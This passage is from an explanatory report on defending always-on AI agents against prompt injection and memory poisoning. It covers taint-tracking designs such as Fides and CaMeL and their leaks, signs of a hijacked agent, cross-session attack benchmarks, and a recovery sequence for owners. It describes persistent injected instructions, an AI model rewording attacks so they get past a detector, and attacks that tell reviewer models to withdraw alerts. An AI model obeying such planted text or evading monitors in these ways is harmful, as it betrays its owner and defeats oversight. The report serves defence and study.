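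Maloyan and Namiot did not measure how often the gate would interrupt ordinary tasks, or how often it could be bypassed by an adaptive attacker, one who knows the defence and designs attacks around it. They plan to test it with five kinds of adaptive attack and 50 harmless tasks, but a limited search found no published results. They report that OpenClaw's maintainers declined an earlier community proposal for similar defences because it lacked empirical evidence. The new design is far more precise than that proposal but also lacks such evidence so far.

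### How one untrusted item affects a long session

The gate could seriously disrupt ordinary use because each action inherits the sources of the whole session. Suppose the owner asks for the plant-watering reminder after the agent has summarised a stranger's email. The email has nothing to do with the reminder, but it has been in the context window, so the gate blocks the reminder unless it is approved. Security researchers call this spread of untrusted status "taint".

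Summarizing the conversation doesn't lift the block, because the summary inherits the email's sources. In *APPA*, Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026) prove that no amount of further reading can lift such a block in a similar system. If each exchange had an independent 5% chance of bringing in untrusted text, only about 8% of sessions would still be free of such text after 50 exchanges.

An always-on agent may lose its clean state much sooner. If its heartbeat reads incoming mail in the main conversation every half hour, a single message from a stranger taints everything the agent does there afterwards. A stranger's note in MEMORY.md would also taint every new session that loads the file.

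The owner would then have to approve most actions with outside or lasting effects, which would probably bring back the problem of approval fatigue.

### Fides and CaMeL

Two systems from 2025 reduce this problem by keeping untrusted text away from the planner, the model that chooses actions. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) introduced one of them, Fides, a Microsoft system that labels data as trusted or untrusted and as public or confidential. When a tool returns untrusted text, Fides stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool without reading the text, so its context remains trusted.

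If the planner needs information from the text, it can query a second model that has no tools, and can limit the answer to yes or no. Fides then checks each tool call against a policy. For a message, the policy can require a trusted recipient but allow untrusted content. A similar policy for scheduled tasks could allow a reminder's wording to come from an email but block a destination address that came from one. D2 doesn't make this distinction.

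Costa and colleagues tested Fides on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks. The table gives the share of tasks that GPT-4o agents completed when not under attack. The ordinary planner reads tool results directly, so when policy checks are on, a single untrusted result can block its later actions.

| Tasks | Ordinary planner, no checks | Ordinary planner, with checks | Fides, with checks |
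|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The middle column shows roughly how much D2 might reduce the agent's usefulness to an owner who never approves anything. The travel result did not fall, because the policy allowed many travel tools to run after the agent had read untrusted text. After correcting AgentDojo's scoring, the researchers counted 152 successful attacks against the ordinary planner and 21 against Fides without policy checks, and none against either with them. GPT-4o is now an old model, and it often used the variables incorrectly. OpenAI's o1 did better with Fides, so current models may lose less usefulness.

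CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, separates planning from reading more strictly. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it, one model sees only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A second model extracts values from untrusted text but can't call tools. An interpreter runs the program, records where each value came from and who may read it, and checks a policy before each tool call. As with other fixed plans, an injection can't add a step but can still corrupt a value.

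Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found gaps in this tracking. Suppose a program sets a public variable to "rich" and changes it only if the bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the change never runs, so CaMeL leaves the variable marked as public even though its value now reveals that the balance isn't low. CaMeL also retries failed programs outside the part of the system that tracks information, so an attacker could use repeated failures to extract a secret bit by bit. Switching on CaMeL's policy checks halved its success on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Garby and colleagues' own agent has machine-checked proofs and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks in those tasks.

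These designs can also greatly increase token use. When *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applied them to agents that operate a computer, the version based on CaMeL added 1.88 times an unprotected agent's tokens. The version based on Fides added 29.6 times as many, because it called the planner again with the full history at every step.

### Provenance that survives between sessions

Fides alone does not stop a sleeper channel. According to *MemLineage* (2026), Fides erases its labels at the end of each run, so a stranger's tip saved to memory could return later without any sign of its origin. *MemLineage* attaches the label to the memory entry itself, as D2 does, and adds cryptographic protection against tampering.

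Another approach, described in *PerMIT* (2026), keeps untrusted memories out of the planning model's context by giving the model only a reference to them. The text becomes trusted only after the system shows it to the user and the user confirms it. An untrusted note in memory therefore doesn't taint a new session, though the user may still confirm a hostile one by mistake.

Kravchenko and colleagues let an agent read untrusted material in a temporary copy of the session. A copy that reads a public bug report might return only a ticket number, a severity level and the name of the affected component. The system then discards the copy, and the main session stays clean if the owner's policy accepts those fields as trusted. The copy could still return a false severity level.

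In the researchers' tests, no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs, and the agents completed between 64% and 91% of their tasks, depending on the model and the test set. On one set of corporate tasks, the full system completed 88% with GPT-5.6 Luna, compared with 56.5% without the temporary copies. The runs repeated only 44 task designs.

None of these tests used Maloyan and Namiot's gate, but two newer studies offer methods for evaluating it. *ZoneClaw* (2026) runs an attack on OpenClaw in two phases and carries only the agent's stored files into the second, which separates the effect of persistence from that of an ordinary injection. *SPIDES* (2026) tests a defence for browser agents on five recent models. The defence blocked every attack in the test, and the study also counts how many harmless tasks an agent completes within a given number of approvals. The same count for D2 would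 show how often an always-on agent has to interrupt its owner.

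## Detecting a hijacked agent and removing the attacker

The owner of a hijacked agent has to find the attacker's channel from traces in files, settings and logs. If the channel is built from the agent's own features, each trace can also have an ordinary cause.

### Signs of a hijacked agent

| Sign | Log or comparison that shows it | Innocent activity that looks the same |
|---|---|---|
| A changed instruction file | A line-by-line comparison with a saved copy | The owner adjusted the agent's tone, or an update replaced a template |
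| A memory the owner can't explain | The entry's date, matched to that day's session transcript | The agent guessed a preference or summarised a conversation badly |
| A new timer | The agent's job list and run history, and the operating system's list of scheduled tasks | The owner forgot about a reminder, or a program installed its own updater |
| A new chat integration or approved sender | A comparison of the current configuration with a saved copy | The owner or a colleague connected another service |
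| Repeated requests to one outside address | Network logs from a firewall or router | The agent checks mail, news or software updates |
| An action no user requested | The transcript's tool calls, compared with the user's messages | A standing job that the owner set up earlier |

A file comparison shows which lines changed but not who changed them. To find out who did, an investigator needs the time of the change and the transcript from around that time, but the transcript may not record the edit. In the HiddenLayer attack, it would have contained the command that started the script but not the script's changes to HEARTBEAT.md.

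An action without a request is weak evidence of a hijack on its own, because people use always-on agents so that they don't have to ask each time. The investigator has to trace the action to a standing instruction and then find out who wrote it.

Several signs that involve the same address or account are much stronger evidence than one alone. Suppose SOUL.md contains a web address that the owner never wrote, the network log shows a request to that address after every heartbeat, and no user message mentions it. Searching older transcripts and mail for the address may reveal the email or page that introduced it. This works well for addresses and account names, which an agent tends to copy exactly, but less well for an instruction that the agent has paraphrased.

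The log of tool calls may also help show how the attack worked. *Forensic Trajectory Signatures for Agent Memory Poisoning Detection* (Leong, 2026) reports that attacks through an agent's memory leave different sequences of tool calls from prompt injections that bypass it, so an investigator could tell them apart without reading the conversation. This matters for the clean-up because deleting a hostile email is not enough if the agent has already saved its contents to memory.

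If several memories look suspicious, an investigator can remove one, rerun the task and see whether the agent's behaviour changes. *DriftGuard* (2026), which proposes a detector for harmful changes caused by memory, notes that testing 20 retrieved memories this way takes 20 reruns, each with new actions and a new evaluation. The reruns also need a sandbox with imitation tools, or they could repeat the theft.

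### The privacy cost of logs

An investigator can tell from a log of tool names, times and destinations that an agent contacted a server. To find out why, they usually also need the text the model received, including emails, documents and memories. A full log of prompts therefore duplicates much of the owner's private information or a company's confidential information. It also contains messages from people who never agreed to have an agent read them or to have anyone keep a copy.

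Security logs can also be a target, because an agent that can read its own logs might be made to reveal private information in them. Wang, He and colleagues studied a similar risk in *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory*. They designed prompts that extract private information from the interactions stored in an agent's memory, and tested them on two agents. Keeping logs on a separate machine, where the agent can add entries but can't read or change old ones, avoids this risk and also protects the evidence from a hijacked agent.

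Owners can limit the privacy risk of logs by keeping full text for a short time and the bare record of actions for longer. But stored instructions may take effect long after they arrive. If the hostile email arrived five weeks before the theft and the owner keeps text for two weeks, the log will contain the theft but not its origin. Automatically removing personal details can also hinder an investigation, because investigators often need to search for the email addresses and account names that were removed. A reasonable compromise is to keep a complete record of lasting changes, such as edits to instruction files and new timers, for much longer than ordinary conversation. These changes are rarer, so the record is smaller, though even a single saved memory can be very private.

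### Attacks spread over several sessions

Many security filters judge one message or one session at a time. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026) explains that this fails against delayed attacks because the session in which the harm occurs may contain no new hostile text. The agent inherits the attacker's content from earlier work. The study found that agents that resisted most attacks in a single interaction were still vulnerable when the attacker's content persisted in the conversation, memory or a skill.

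An attacker can also split the harmful act across sessions. The agent might list the available data sources in one session, summarise a configuration file for internal notes in a later one, and send a "status report" to an outside address in a third. A reviewer who sees only one of these sessions has little reason to object.

*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) presents a benchmark of 54 simulated scenarios, each with a written policy for what the agent may do. In 26 of them, an attack spans many individually harmless sessions. Another 14 contain only ordinary work, and the last 14 contain harmless work that resembles an attack, such as a long series of routine approvals followed by one more request.

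Azarafrooz compared three ways of using Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a detector. The model read each session separately, the whole log at once, or only up to 50 messages that a scoring program had ranked as the most unusual.

He then had Claude Opus 4.7 reword the sessions that the session-by-session check had flagged, to make them look like authorised work. The model had to keep concrete details such as web addresses and file paths. With up to six attempts at each session, it got 90 of 113 past the check.

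| What the detector read | Original attacks caught | Reworded attacks caught | False alarms, ordinary work | False alarms, work resembling an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| The whole log | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| Up to 50 selected messages | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 3 of 14 |

After the rewording, the detector flagged no individual session in 12 of the attacks. (The text says both 12 and 14, but the results support 12.) Reading the whole log caught five of the 12, including the only scenario that modelled C2 through an agent's persistent memory. The selection of 50 messages also caught that scenario. This is only one simulated case, but it is the benchmark's closest match to the attacks on OpenClaw.

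Giving the detector more text did not always help. In six of the reworded attacks, it flagged at least one session when given each session separately but flagged nothing when given the whole log. The longest log filled less than 15% of the model's context window, so the model had received every message. Azarafrooz attributes the misses to dilution, in which a few suspicious messages have little effect on the detector's output because they are surrounded by so much apparently authorised work.

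The results favour selective reading, but the margin is not reliable. The 95% confidence intervals overlap, at about 54% to 86% for 19 catches in 26 and about 32% to 68% for 13 in 26. The detectors and the rewording program all came from Anthropic's model family, and Azarafrooz did not try to improve the prompts. The selective detector gave only one verdict per scenario, so its score does not show whether it would have raised the alarm before the harm occurred.

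Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary and a colleague at the University of Regina examined 2,614 simulated attack trajectories, each a sequence of steps by an agent with memory. The colleague describes the study in an article that Stuff republished from The Conversation. There were four types of attack: chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggering (a later cue activates the stored text) and slow drift (behaviour changes gradually).

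Checks of individual steps could miss backdoor and slow-drift attacks until their effects appeared in later interactions. In some trajectories the agent's behaviour looked worse, then better, before the attack succeeded. An owner who sees odd behaviour one day and normal behaviour the next therefore can't conclude that the problem has gone away. The article gives no detection or false-alarm rates, so it supports watching an agent over time but not any particular detector.

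*Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) also argues for repeated testing over time. It found that a monitor could detect most memory-related risks from the entries an agent had retrieved, before the model produced its output. This suggests that retrieval is a useful point for a check, since that is when an old instruction returns to the context window.

### Simulated attacks and real prevalence

Neither set of simulated attacks can show how many real agents attackers have hijacked. Azarafrooz chose the share of attacks in his benchmark (48%), and the other researchers chose how many trajectories to examine (2,614).

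The usefulness of an alarm depends on the proportion of agents that are actually hijacked. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 agents are hijacked, that a detector catches 73% of them, and that one healthy agent in ten does work resembling an attack. At the selective detector's false-alarm rate for such work (3 in 14), the security team would receive about 214 false alarms and seven real ones, even if ordinary work triggered none. If 100 agents were hijacked, about a quarter of the alarms would be real. Ordinary work could also add many more false alarms, because zero in 14 ordinary scenarios is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about 19%.

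Simulations can also make attacks look easier than they are. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes MINJA, an attack that plants memories through ordinary queries. Its developers reported that agents stored the planted text in over 95% of cases and that the attack succeeded in over 70%. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) tested memory poisoning on health-record agents and found that it was much less effective when the agents already had legitimate memories. An agent with a year of real notes may therefore be harder to mislead than a newly installed one.

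Microsoft (2026) reported in February that companies were embedding prompts in web links to influence what AI assistants remember and recommend. These attempts affected several assistants, with results that varied by platform and over time. The aim was promotion rather than remote control, so this is a milder form of the problem, but it shows that people outside laboratories try to plant memories.

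### Asking the agent to inspect itself

If an owner asks the agent whether anyone has tampered with it, a "no" is weak evidence. The attacker's text may still be in the model's context window and may present the changes as the owner's wishes. The model may also lack access to the evidence, such as an operating-system task, or fail to look for it. Rehberger's OpenClaw agent did not detect the change to its heartbeat instruction until later.

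If an agent says it has been hijacked, its answer is more useful when it names a particular line or job, because the owner can check that without relying on the agent. The answer still isn't proof, since models raise false alarms and can misread legitimate instructions.

A separate model with no tools, given copies of the files, is a better reviewer. It has no history with the attacker, but the files can still mislead it. Azarafrooz's benchmark includes attacks in which the attacker finishes by telling the reviewer that the earlier sessions were an authorised security drill and asking it to withdraw the alert. The benchmark counts a withdrawn alert as a missed attack, because the reviewer cannot verify a claim that arrives in the same log as the attack. In other scenarios, harmless-looking messages form an injection only when a reviewing system joins them into one transcript. Checks that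 don't depend on a model's judgement, such as comparing files with saved copies and listing timers directly, are therefore the decisive ones.

### A recovery sequence

The following order is reasoned from how the demonstrated channels persist, not from trials of recovery.

1. Stop the agent and its gateway, so that it can't check in again or alter more files. Leave the computer on for now, because shutting it down erases the list of running programs and open connections.
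2. Copy the transcripts, job history, configuration, instruction files, memory and network logs to a device that the agent can't reach. Later steps will change this evidence, and the owner needs it to date the first hostile text.
3. Disconnect the host from the network. Stopping the agent does not stop a conventional implant. If data is visibly leaving or files are disappearing, this step should come first, even at the cost of some evidence.
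4. Inspect every timer and integration, including the operating system's scheduler, startup files, scripts that run before each prompt, and the list of approved senders. This comes before any repair of the files, because a surviving task can undo it, as in Zenity's layered attack.
5. Restore the instruction files, skills and memory from a copy that predates the first hostile text. Deleting only the lines that look wrong may leave reworded versions elsewhere.
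6. Check the host for a conventional implant, preferably with tools started from a separate, trusted drive. Malware on a running system can hide from programs on the same system.
7. Replace the credentials that the agent or host could reach, because stolen keys work from anywhere.
8. Restart the agent with fewer permissions, in case some hostile text remains. The owner can restore tools one at a time while watching the network log for the old addresses.

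The backup chosen in the fifth step must date from before the hostile text arrived, which may have been weeks before the first strange behaviour. A backup made in between also contains the attacker's instruction. An older copy is safer but loses more of what the agent has legitimately learned. The owner can add back facts from the lost period by hand, as long as they come from the owner's knowledge and not from the agent's summary.

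There is little evidence on whether more selective cleaning works. *Hidden in Memory* (2026), a study of delayed memory poisoning, did not systematically test deletion, correction or user review of memories as defences. The owner should also delete the original email or document, so that a later search can't retrieve it.

The owner should revoke the old credentials from another device as soon as theft seems likely, without waiting for the earlier steps. They should not put new credentials on the host until it is clean, because an implant could steal those too.

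### When to rebuild the host

Cleaning is reasonable if the agent could not execute commands on the host, or if a sandbox contained those commands and logs stored elsewhere show what the agent did. In either case, the attacker's influence is mostly in text and settings that the owner can compare with a saved copy.

Rebuilding, which means erasing the disk and reinstalling the operating system from a trusted source, is safer if the agent ran unknown code outside a sandbox. The attacker could have changed anything the agent's account could change, and more if that account had administrator rights. Finding one implant doesn't rule out another. Gaps in the logs also favour rebuilding, because otherwise the owner would have to prove that nothing happened during the missing hours. By this standard, both the HiddenLayer and Zenity attacks would call for a rebuild.

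A new operating system does not help if the owner copies the old workspace back. A poisoned SOUL.md would give the new agent the same instructions, so the fifth step still applies, and any restored programs or scripts must come from a trusted source. Rebuilding also leaves online accounts unchanged, so the owner has to check them separately for forwarding rules, connected apps and login sessions that the attacker may have added.
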